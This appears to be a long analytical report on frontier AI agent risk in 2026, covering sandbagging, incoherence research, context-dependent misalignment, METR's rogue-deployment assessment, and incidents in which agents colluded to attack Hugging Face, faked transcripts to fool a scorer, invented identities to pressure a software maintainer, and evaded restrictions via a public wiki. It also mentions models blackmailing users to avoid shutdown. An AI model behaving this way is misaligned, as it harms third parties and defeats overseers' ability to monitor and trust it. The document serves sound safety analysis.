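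That result is fairly reassuring about Mythos Preview, but Anthropic didn't use the method in its most realistic audits. It also had no direct evidence that the method would expose a model that misbehaved only when it thought the stakes were real. For Mythos 5.2, cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much evaluation awareness changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction. The criticism seems fair, since the direction matters a lot. A model that suspects a test might behave better, or it might take more risks because it thinks nothing is at stake.

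The second possibility has already caused trouble. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. In a letter to the company, the office of US Representative Casar quotes Anthropic's account of Mythos 5. The model correctly recognized that what it was about to do would be an attack if its surroundings were real, and then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation."

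So even a recent model can misjudge its situation badly when it matters. Such mistakes would make a long secret plan harder, because an agent that can't tell real systems from simulated ones doesn't know when it is safe to act. They also make accidents more likely. As developers test models in realistic simulations more often, it becomes more reasonable for a model to assume that a strange situation is another test.

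### Sandbagging and other reasons to doubt the scores

A model that recognizes a test of concealment could fail it on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Phuong and colleagues took no measures against this. The older models they tested probably couldn't have sandbagged, given how little they noticed about their surroundings, but the same tests would be less convincing with a newer model.

Anthropic considered sandbagging unlikely for Mythos Preview. The model's scores on the side-task tests were slightly above those of earlier models, as expected from ordinary progress. To fake this, Mythos Preview would have had to work out a plausible score and aim for it without showing this in its chain of thought. The argument is reasonable but not independent of the others, because it assumes that Anthropic is right about opaque reasoning and that the model can't do such planning silently.

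Anthropic was surprised that Opus 4.6 beat the more capable Mythos Preview on two of the tests. In a test of AI research ability, it also found one case where Mythos Preview had several unfairly good solutions and deliberately submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. This case shows that the model could lower its score to influence what people believed about it, but a single case doesn't show a pattern.

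The tests could also understate the model's ability even if it isn't sandbagging. The side-task and password tests put the secret in the prompt, and the model may be more likely to reveal such a secret than a goal it had acquired in training. None of the tests involve the actions that worry Anthropic most, such as smuggling out a model's weights or undermining safety research. A model might be better or worse at those than at the test tasks.

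Evaluators usually counter sandbagging by training a model on the test itself, so that it reveals what it can do. This works badly for tests of concealment, because training a model to get past a monitor that reads its chain of thought would teach it to conceal, making its score unrealistically high. Anthropic suggests giving a model a hidden goal through training and then measuring how well it keeps that goal secret during ordinary work, with no secret in the prompt or artificial task to make it suspicious. Anthropic had not done this when it assessed Mythos Preview, so it could not rule out sandbagging on the side-task tests.

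## As agents improve, do they fail by pursuing wrong goals or by acting inconsistently?

An agent whose goal changed every few days couldn't carry out a months-long plan, even if it could hide its actions perfectly. The effects of its harmful actions would also mostly cancel out. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 small unwanted actions, each of which moves some outcome one step up or down. The outcome will typically end up within about 100 steps of where it began if the directions are random, but 10,000 steps away if they are all the same. Individual random actions can still do damage, but only by accident. So if agents' failures stay random as their ability grows, accidents will remain a larger risk than deliberate harm for longer.

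### The hot mess hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent entities tend to behave less coherently, meaning that a single goal explains less of what they do. People, for example, are very intelligent, yet they abandon plans, want incompatible things and undermine their own efforts. The theory challenges a common view that a dangerous AI would pursue one wrong goal with superhuman competence.

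The evidence was a small survey in which four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, animals, well-known humans and institutions. Five others ranked them all by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. In every category, the more intelligent entities tended to rank lower for coherence. But the survey recorded opinions, and a simple thing may seem coherent only because its behavior is easy to describe. A thermostat has one apparent goal and a government has hundreds, some of which conflict, but the government is much better at achieving its goals.

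### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested the hypothesis on AI models, with Sohl-Dickstein as one of the authors. They ran a model many times on the same question and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual runs differ from that average. Their measure of incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

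incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

A score of 0 means the model fails the same way every time, and a score of 1 means none of its error is systematic.

Suppose an agent tries to repair a program ten times, and a test checks each repair. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the correct result is 1. If eight repairs pass, the average is 0.8 and the squared bias is 0.2², or 0.04. The variance is 0.16, so the incoherence is 0.16/(0.04 + 0.16), or 0.8.

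| Repairs that pass | Squared bias | Variance | Total error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 2 of 10 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.2 |
| 5 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 8 of 10 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.8 |

With a single test, the incoherence equals the pass rate. With several tests, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors. An agent that always passes one test and never passes another therefore has an incoherence of 0, while an agent that passes each test half the time has an incoherence of 0.5.

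In the summer of 2025, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3. The tests included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, real software repairs, and questions about AI safety, such as whether the model would accept being disconnected. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question. For multiple-choice questions they mainly used a logarithmic version of the measure, but other versions gave similar results.

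### Longer reasoning, harder questions and larger models

The most consistent finding was that errors in every type of task became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers chose one question about being disconnected as an example because the answers varied so much. Sonnet 4 switched between its two options almost every time they asked it.

The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. On easy questions, larger Qwen3 models' errors were more coherent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, the larger models' errors tended to be less coherent, but this trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on general knowledge questions, while the errors of Meta's Llama 3 models did not become less coherent on the hardest ones.

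The researchers also trained very small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger models did better overall, but bias fell much faster with size than variance did. Hägele and colleagues interpret this to mean that models learn the right target sooner than they learn to move toward it steadily.

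They concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their example, an AI intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Why random errors are limited reassurance

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise even as the model becomes more reliable. Suppose an older agent has a squared bias of 0.20 and a variance of 0.20, and a newer one has 0.01 and 0.03. Incoherence has risen from 50% to 75%, but bias and variance have both fallen, and the total error is a tenth of what it was. Incoherence also doesn't measure how much harm the errors do. If 99 of an agent's 100 failures are random mistakes that each waste an hour, and in the other it deliberately deletes a company's backups, that one failure does most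 of the harm.

The formula above would count some deliberate misbehavior as random. Hägele and colleagues equate the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal with bias, which is reasonable for an agent that misbehaves nearly every time. But an agent that passes a test in 99 runs and deliberately sabotages the work in one would have an incoherence of 0.99. Acting rarely and at random can be a sensible strategy for copies of a model that can't communicate with each other, so a careful saboteur could appear incoherent.

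Consistent errors also don't imply a wrong goal. GPT-5 failed every run on about a third of METR's tasks of around two hours, and had mixed results on another third. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its incoherence overall would be only about 0.17. Its failures were mostly systematic, but probably because it couldn't do some of the tasks. The same problem affects the experiment with very small models, where the smallest had high bias because they were bad at following the correct path, not because they were pursuing a different goal.

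Longer reasoning may be linked to incoherence because models reason longer about harder questions. To check this, the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. The longer ones were substantially more incoherent, though about as accurate, which rules out differences between questions as the explanation. But a short argument may make only one answer plausible, while a long one could support several. An agent that has become incoherent may also take more steps as a result. When the researchers instead gave models a larger reasoning budget, incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so more reasoning is probably not harmful in itself.

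An agent can be dangerous without being fully consistent. Companies and armies achieve large things even though their members have conflicting aims. An agent with a 40-hour task horizon keeps to one purpose long enough to finish some week-long projects. An agent that lost track of its task after an hour would be hard to sell, so developers have a commercial reason to make agents coherent enough to finish such projects, however the remaining errors divide between wrong goals and inconsistency.

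### The authors' response and a reanalysis

Hägele and colleagues revised their public summary after other researchers raised objections like these. They now describe the relationship between intelligence and incoherence as inconsistent, and call the result on longer tasks their most robust finding. They also accept that their method needs a known correct answer, which limits what it can show about hidden goals.

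Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for goals that developers train into a model by mistake. They divide bias into the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. A more capable model can close the first gap by learning its training objective better, but this doesn't close the second. For example, if training rewards a coding agent whenever its tests pass, the agent may learn to edit the tests, and a better agent will do this more reliably. They believed that their own tasks had no meaningful flaw of this kind, but real training does. Anthropic saw some reward hacking while training Mythos Preview, and says it reduced the direct effects but did not eliminate them.

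In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the multiple-choice data and found a more basic problem with the results on model size. The logarithmic measure is roughly the share of runs that depart from the model's most common answer, divided by the share that miss the correct answer. If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the ratio is 1. A model that answers correctly eight times out of nine therefore gets the maximum score for incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times and the correct answer once scores 0.125.

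This can make a better model look more incoherent. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to 30 questions out of 100, and slips on 10% of its runs on the other 70. Its incoherence is 7/37, or about 0.19. If a stronger model always gives the same wrong answer to five questions and slips on 5% of its runs on the other 95, its incoherence is 4.75/9.75, or about 0.49, which is more than twice as high even though it slips half as often.

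Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the same data, including how often two runs disagree and how often a model misses a question it usually gets right. On the hardest fifth of the general knowledge questions, all four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. The same was true of the science questions. So the larger models were more consistent in the ordinary sense, even where their incoherence score rose.

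The finding about longer reasoning is less vulnerable to this criticism. Models were less accurate on questions they reasoned about for longer. Lower accuracy should have reduced the ratio, but the ratio rose. Graham and colleagues did not retest that finding.

### Do newer models contradict themselves?

Graham and colleagues also built their own test from 175 short questions. Each question was either high-stakes or had a clear answer, so that neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain a contradiction. One question was what the model would do if it found a way to copy itself onto servers outside its developers' control. They asked a model each question 20 times, and Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the answers into groups so that no single agent could sincerely hold positions from two different groups.

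The sixteen ordinary models, which included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, they gave 20 compatible answers to 71% to 94% of the questions. This test is the closest thing to a later replication, and it suggests recent models are fairly stable. But it was designed to flag only glaring contradictions, and developers may have trained their models to give standard answers to such questions. It also used single replies, with reasoning switched off for most of the models that offer it, so it can't show whether an agent stays consistent over a week of work.

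Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code took the equivalent of about 2.4 positions per question. Another, trained on answers that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography, was as likely to name Hitler when a user asked "Who am I?" as when asked who the model was, so it had apparently learned to bring up Hitler everywhere rather than to behave as him.

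Safety researchers use such models as stand-ins for an AI with a wrong goal, but the models may be more inconsistent and easier to catch than an AI that really had one. Some of the inconsistency may come from a general loss of ability, since the insecure-code model also scored 16 percentage points lower on a test of school mathematics. But other inconsistent models did no worse on that test. Mixing harmless examples into the training data restored consistency in two models that had been trained to give politically slanted answers about economics, which suggests that narrow training was partly to blame.

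### Misaligned only in some contexts

A model can be inconsistent overall and still act deliberately in particular situations. Anthropic's risk assessment of Mythos Preview therefore separates two kinds of misalignment. With coherent misalignment, the model behaves like a single agent with a broadly consistent unwanted goal, and that goal influences most of what it does, even when its behavior looks normal. With context-dependent misalignment, the model is more like a collection of agents that different situations bring out, and at least one of them is misaligned. Anthropic treats these as the ends of a spectrum, from misalignment on nearly every input to misalignment on a single prompt. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 already used the distinction in February 2026, and found limited context-dependent misalignment but no dangerous coherent goals.

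Misbehavior can be deliberate even if the unwanted goal lasts only as long as the act. An agent might do honest work except when it reads that its developer is about to replace it, and then copy its instructions to another machine and delete the record. An evaluator who looked at all its sessions together would see a rare, apparently random fault, while one who looked only at sessions with that trigger would see the same purposeful act every time. Whether the fault counts as variance or bias therefore depends on whether the evaluator knows about the trigger.

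A more concrete example comes from earlier simulations, in which models from several companies blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic believes its own models learned this pattern from the general text they were first trained on, and that later training didn't suppress it in every situation. Blackmail requires a target, a threat and a purpose, so it is hard to call a random slip, although the same models do ordinary work without threatening anyone. In a follow-up, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which leading models covertly changed code and mislabeled transcripts to influence what happened later.

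Anthropic considers coherent misalignment, where a model has the same unwanted goal in every context, more dangerous than misalignment with a narrow trigger, for three reasons. A coherently misaligned model is more likely to act on its best opportunities, which may never occur when a narrow trigger is present. It can also take a small step in one session to prepare for a larger one in another. And if the goal was active throughout training, any misalignment that survived is more likely to be careful and covert, because training would have penalized open misbehavior.

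But coherent misalignment is also easier to find, because many more situations can reveal it. A model with a narrow trigger may pass almost any test because it is safe in the situations the test covers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common training interventions can hide misalignment behind contextual triggers, so that a model seems safe until a trigger appears. Anthropic therefore relies more on monitoring real use to find this kind of misalignment. It expects it to be less severe, because it sees no reason why leftovers from early training would be strategic or covert. That is plausible for most leftovers, but Anthropic's own definition allows them to be strategic and covert.

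Like a memory file, a record of earlier work can carry misbehavior from one context to the next. An outside partner gave an early version of Mythos Preview a partly finished AI research project whose earlier steps included small acts of sabotage. This version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to actively continue the sabotage. The testers had written the earlier steps themselves, so this doesn't show that Mythos Preview would start such sabotage.

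### What this means for agents of late 2026

Much of the known misbehavior of recent agents is systematic but doesn't come from a single hidden goal. In the Cornell study, for example, agents usually did something unsafe when they met a simulated error, but almost never in successful runs without one. A tendency so strong and so dependent on the situation isn't random, and it doesn't require a goal beyond finishing the task. Making agents more consistent would not remove it by itself, though better training could.

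There is much less evidence for coherent misalignment. Anthropic deliberately tried to produce misaligned models and found that small changes to its normal training process did not readily make them coherently or subtly misaligned. It has limited confidence that this finding still holds, because it tested Sonnet 4 models, which were much less capable than Mythos Preview. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged severe misalignment across most contexts to be very unlikely in its newest models, but it was less confident that it would contain the harm if that judgment was wrong.

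The hot mess results are therefore weak evidence that accidents will remain the larger risk. They make it more plausible that an agent will fail inconsistently at a very long task, which would hinder a concealed operation lasting months. But they are little evidence about whether an agent would commit a short deliberate act in the one situation that prompts it. To learn more, researchers would have to run the latest agents many times on the same long tasks, vary the circumstances, and record whether the harmful failures tend toward the same result.

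## What have agents already done, and was it deliberate?

Most of the evidence on agents' abilities comes from tests in which researchers asked an agent to hide something, or gave it a task and recorded where it failed. In 2026, agents broke into a company's computers and tried to deceive strangers without anyone telling them to. Investigators could read much of what these agents wrote at the time, so the incidents show which abilities agents combine in practice and what they use them for.

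### What METR concluded in the spring

In May 2026, METR published its *Frontier Risk Report* on the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought, and shared private information such as how employees used its agents and how it monitored those agents.

METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. For example, agents working on a company's code might start extra copies of themselves on spare chips. METR sorted the evidence into means (roughly, capability), motive (roughly, propensity) and opportunity.

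The evidence on means came from six benchmarks, information from the companies, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to imitate sunlight. In one benchmark, agents had to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. METR found they could recreate programs that would take a person weeks. The agents' weaknesses were strategic judgment, stealth and modeling adversaries.

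To assess motive, METR collected incidents from public reports, AI companies and its own tests. It rated each one by how far the agent had knowingly overstepped its limits and how much it had done to hide this. Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish hard tasks, or to appear to have finished them. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

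On opportunity, METR found that the companies' monitoring had caught many harmful actions but varied in quality. Most reassuringly, none of the companies' best models could do long step-by-step reasoning without writing it down.

METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it robust against a serious effort to find and stop it. It expected more robust deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

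The podcaster Robert Wiblin summarized METR's finding by saying that agents could start minimal rogue deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals." That goes beyond METR's definition, which doesn't depend on whose goal the agents are pursuing. METR's evidence on motive mostly concerned agents cheating at their work.

The companies took part voluntarily, and any of them could have withdrawn without METR announcing it. They could remove private information from the public report, though they had no right to approve its conclusions. METR admits it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly because it depends on good relations with the companies. The absence of worse incidents from the report is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the audit had been compulsory.

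### Seven hundred agents attack Hugging Face

The largest known incident began during a July 2026 test in which OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent must attack a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve this way, which they did not intend. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they shared an internal service for installing software. On July 8, an agent with an impossible task realized that other agents could see what it left on this service, and asked them for help.

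*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had joined this message board and sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and gained access to its internal systems and some private data. About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, running without its usual filters against hacking.

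Most of the agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how the automated scorer they expected to face worked, so that they could fool it. They did not need to steal the answers, because within hours of starting the board they had worked out how to generate the flag for any of their tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that the scorer would check their records and reject any flag they had not obtained through the specified flaw. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 of them. An AI model assigned these labels, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

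Hundreds of agents had spent days trying to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include it. They could have earned full marks without the attack by submitting the flags they already had. This fits METR's finding in the spring that agents' technical skill was well ahead of their strategic judgment.

The agents' planning and coordination were more impressive. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget, so plans could outlast the agent that made them. While it was active, the newer agent gave out roughly a tenth of the assignments on the board. Of the 30 other agents Wijk and colleagues sampled, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents also developed rules for pausing or vetoing each other's work. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically.

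They also made many mistakes. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, heard nothing and went ahead. Others overwrote each other's work. But the group could tolerate many failures. Agents that were nearly out of budget, or thought they had already spoiled their own chances, volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own tasks. In one case, an agent announced a dangerous test and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat it. When copies are expendable and share their results, failed attempts do the group little harm, so the group can carry out a much longer plan than you would expect from the reliability of any single agent.

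### What the agents knew and whom they deceived

The break-in at Hugging Face was not an accident. The agents' instructions made it clear that only the specified flaw counted. In the reasoning that the investigators described in August, many agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical. One admitted that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the models may not have considered what they were doing to be cheating, and that OpenAI saw no malicious intent. The agents' reasoning contradicts the first of these claims.

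A few agents refused to take part. Others objected to particular tactics, such as emailing the owner of a dataset from a computer they had broken into. But Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, and none of them did so. Some thought it wasn't their job, and others saw no easy way to do it.

A Google DeepMind experiment had a different result. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes 100 Gemini agents working on 71 mathematics problems under instructions not to cheat. After about an hour, one agent found a flaw in the program that checked the proofs. Within 27 minutes, the agents had "solved" all 34 remaining problems. Fourteen percent used the exploit, some only after seeing cheats overtake them, and 62% never noticed it. The other 24% refused and objected, and some filed formal reports through a feedback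 channel that nobody monitored. The two cases involved different models and tasks, so they aren't strictly comparable, but agents may be more likely to report cheating when they have a channel for it.

The agents in the July attack put considerable effort into faking records. At least a fifth of them were clearly interested in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked command results. All the fakes the investigators found were small, obvious tests. The agents' stated aim was nearly always to fool the automated scorer. They also evaded automated security checks that were in their way, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. An agent trying to deceive its developers would first need to hide its reasoning, and these agents made little effort to do that, even though a scorer with access to the full record could have read it.

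The evidence about concealment is less certain than the evidence that the agents knew they were breaking the rules. The transcripts were so long that Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol read most of them, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. They might also have missed skillful fakes.

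OpenAI set the scope of the investigation, which covered events only up to July 13. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents turning back to the company's network from July 13 to 19 and gaining full administrator access to a research cluster. Wijk and colleagues therefore could not examine whether the agents' motives changed when they attacked their own developer. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, argued that dozens of properly independent people should have had as much time and access as they needed (quoted in Nolan, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, 2026).

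### Fake identities in a government test

In late July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, in ten of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in a single run.

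In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer into approving the code. When someone challenged the code publicly, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused to approve the code, and AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the system and stopped all the runs within an hour.

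This agent tried to conceal its actions from people, which agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed to do. It also planned over a long period and adapted when someone became suspicious. But it was not good enough at deception to persuade a cautious person, and it did not hide its traffic from security staff. Coordination played a smaller part, although one agent publicly offered to help others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

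It is much less clear what the agent believed. AISI can't yet tell when the agent understood that the people and projects were real, and describes the evidence so far as mixed. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in a simulation, deceiving him might have seemed part of the exercise, and the harm would count as an accident. It's plausible that the agent thought this, because Anthropic describes Mythos 5 convincing itself that a real network was simulated. The agent's edits don't show whether it did, because a simulated maintainer could also become suspicious.

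Flaws in the test partly explain what the agents did. AISI had not told them to avoid deceiving people, and some prompts wrongly led them to believe that they could not solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But agents sometimes behaved this way even with the correct instructions. In every case, they were trying to solve the challenge.

### Cheating on a public wiki

In another incident, OpenAI agents that were allowed to read the web but not write to it found a way to post on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German-language wiki about programming. The Rundown AI's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions* dates their first successful post to May 24, 2026, and the start of mass coordination to June 16. The agents left about 18,000 posts, asking for answers, pooling results and sharing ways around their restrictions. OpenAI confirmed the incident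 after Reuters reported it in September, and called it an instance of misalignment.

TechSpot reported that when a moderator began deleting the agents' pages in alphabetical order, an agent noticed and created a backup page with a name near the end of the alphabet. The agent had recognized that a person was working against the group, predicted his next step and responded sensibly, which is a very simple form of the adversary modeling that METR had found to be weak.

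Their secrecy was poor, however. Anyone could read the wiki, and Nolan reports that about half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI. The agents went unnoticed mainly because few people visited the site. Once researchers knew what to look for, they found that the agents had reached twelve other websites, Fortune (2026) reported in September.

The researchers could not tell whether the agents were in training or taking a test. If they were in training, cheating could have earned them rewards and become more common. Something like this may have happened with the model behind the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to that model, agents increasingly communicated with each other without authorization and tried to probe the training system for ways to cheat. OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of training agents to work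 in teams.

### Did the agents have goals of their own?

The table compares the three incidents. The ratings are judgments based on the published accounts.

| | Hugging Face attack | AISI test | German wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Strong, over several days | Strong in one agent | Modest |
| Coordination | Hundreds of agents with divided roles | Slight, through public notes | Many agents sharing answers and methods |
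| Awareness that the action was unwanted | Clear from written reasoning | Uncertain | Likely, since they discussed evading restrictions |
| Concealment | Mostly from automated systems | From people, unsuccessfully | Slight |
| Main weakness | Misjudged whether the attack would help | Could not convince a careful person | Worked in public |
| Best description | Knowing rule-breaking for a task | Rule-breaking for a task, or an accident if the agent thought it was in a simulation | Probably knowing rule-breaking for a task |

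None of these incidents is good evidence of an independent goal, meaning one that the agent would still pursue if it no longer had the task. But the Hugging Face attack is hard to classify as rule-breaking for a task. An agent that ruins its own run to give other agents information is no longer doing what its user asked. OpenAI describes agents that stopped considering what would help their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. One noted that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary" work.

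Agents also took on goals from each other. One paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure. Another then posted the word "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorization and continued. An agent with no unwanted goal of its own can evidently acquire one from others within minutes. As far as the published evidence shows, these goals were still aimed at getting past the ExploitGym scorer, and the agents don't appear to have made plans for after the test, which an agent seeking lasting power would have needed.

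Commentators disagree about whether any of this amounts to "going rogue." Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, thought that if anything had failed in the Hugging Face case, "it isn't that the AI wanted to hack something." Haggstrom quotes this in *Going rogue* as an attempt to play down what he considers the clearest warning shot so far. The computer scientist Cal Newport went further than Buckley. He argued that no agent had gone rogue, because systems in ExploitGym are designed to get past restrictions and hack into servers, and that the real problem was OpenAI's sloppiness.

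Newport is right about the sloppiness. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI wasn't running its chain-of-thought monitors on these tests, and although one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board in late May, the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance. But Newport's first argument doesn't excuse the agents. Someone hired to test a bank's vault who breaks into the bank next door has still committed a burglary, even if he used the skills he was hired for. Many of the agents wrote that Hugging Face was not their target.

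Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, said in Scientific American that "rogue" was accurate if it meant behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, but not if it meant that the model had developed malicious goals of its own. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* accepts that the AI was in some sense doing what OpenAI had told it to do, but still describes it as misaligned and rogue. These positions are compatible. The agents deliberately broke rules and damaged a third party's security, and they did so to pass a test. Without that explanation, readers who see the word "rogue" can easily assume the agents were trying to escape or gain power. Avoiding the word has its own risk, because it can make a deliberate act look like a software fault.

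### How well did METR's forecast hold up?

METR's forecast is hard to score because it didn't include a number or a date, but the first signs of what it predicted appeared before METR published its report. OpenAI dates the first entry on one of its agents' message boards to May 12, a week before publication.

The July operation was at least close to a rogue deployment as METR defines it. OpenAI had started each agent but had not authorized them to work together or attack anyone, and its security leaders did not know they were doing so. The operation was also not small, with 1,200 agents on the board. Cotra, who had co-led METR's spring assessment, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the attack came as a surprise, so it seems to have exceeded what at least one of the forecasters expected.

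The operation unexpectedly survived the loss of an earlier message board. In early July, the agents' heavy use of the software service crashed it. OpenAI's security team closed one of the routes the agents had been using and rebuilt the service, which erased the board. After testing resumed, new agents had a replacement board within about a day. They didn't need to defend the first board or even remember it, because they had the same habits as the earlier agents and the opportunity was still there. Stopping one set of agents is therefore not enough if the next set will do the same thing.

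METR had asked whether agents could survive when people are actively looking for them, and the July events did not show that they could. A security alert on July 19 led OpenAI to investigate. It began stopping the test runs that day and connected the activity to Hugging Face the next. The researchers Clark quotes say the agents' activity on the German wiki fell sharply about a day after OpenAI apparently found out. So METR's upper limit on what agents could do in the spring was not clearly out of date by July, although no group of agents had really tested it.

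The comparison is also imperfect because METR had assessed agents in companies' normal internal use, while the July agents were in tests with fewer safeguards. When OpenAI later repeated the tests with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. The company also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. A second assessment on the same terms, which METR tentatively planned for late 2026, would be a better test of the forecast.

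The July events support METR's findings on motive more clearly. Agents facing hard or impossible tasks overstepped their limits and faked evidence to get a passing score, much as METR had described in the spring, but on a far larger scale. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* notes that METR's report had also warned of collusion between AIs.

Investigators established the agents' motives from their written reasoning, which would also have exposed them if OpenAI had been monitoring it. Newer models' reasoning may be less useful for both purposes. Nolan reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much its Astra model's chain of thought could reveal about potential misbehavior. If a group of Astra agents did the same thing, it might be harder for OpenAI to catch them early and for investigators to learn why they did it.

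## Which arguments from inability have developers already given up?

For years, developers' main reason for calling their models safe was that the models couldn't do much damage. In an inability argument, a developer claims that a model lacks an ability the harm would require, so its goals hardly matter. The argument is attractive because abilities are easier to test than motives, but it stops working as models improve. The argument was no longer credible for hacking after hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic has published its reasoning about several generations of its models, so its reports show when it stopped treating them as lacking particular abilities.

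### Two arguments and their assumptions

In 2024, Balesni and colleagues described how a developer could build a safety case against scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. They proposed two inability arguments:

- Scheming inability means that the model can't work out that it should evade or resist its overseers, or can't act on that idea in the setting where it will run.
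- Harm inability means that the model might scheme but couldn't cause a catastrophe, even if nobody tried to stop it.

If either holds, the developer doesn't have to show that the model has good goals or that the monitors work. If neither holds, the developer can still argue that its safeguards would stop a model otherwise able to do the damage. This argument, which Balesni and colleagues call harm control, requires testers who are better at getting around the safeguards than the model is.

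A model's design can sometimes prove inability. GPT-2, for example, has no way to process audio. But it proves little that an agent lacks some kind of access, because a capable agent might obtain the access itself. Developers therefore depend on tests that the model fails, which means making four assumptions:

- The developer has thought of every ability that could lead to the harm.
- The tests cover all of those abilities, or failure on the existing tests reliably predicts failure on the missing ones.
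- The tests are realistic enough for the results to carry over to real use.
- The testers got close to the best performance the model is capable of, so it wasn't sandbagging.

An argument from scheming inability also requires that a model unable to scheme can't cause the same harm another way, for instance by following a plan that a person trained into it. An argument from harm inability probably depends more on the first two assumptions, because there are many more ways to cause a catastrophe than to reason about evading oversight.

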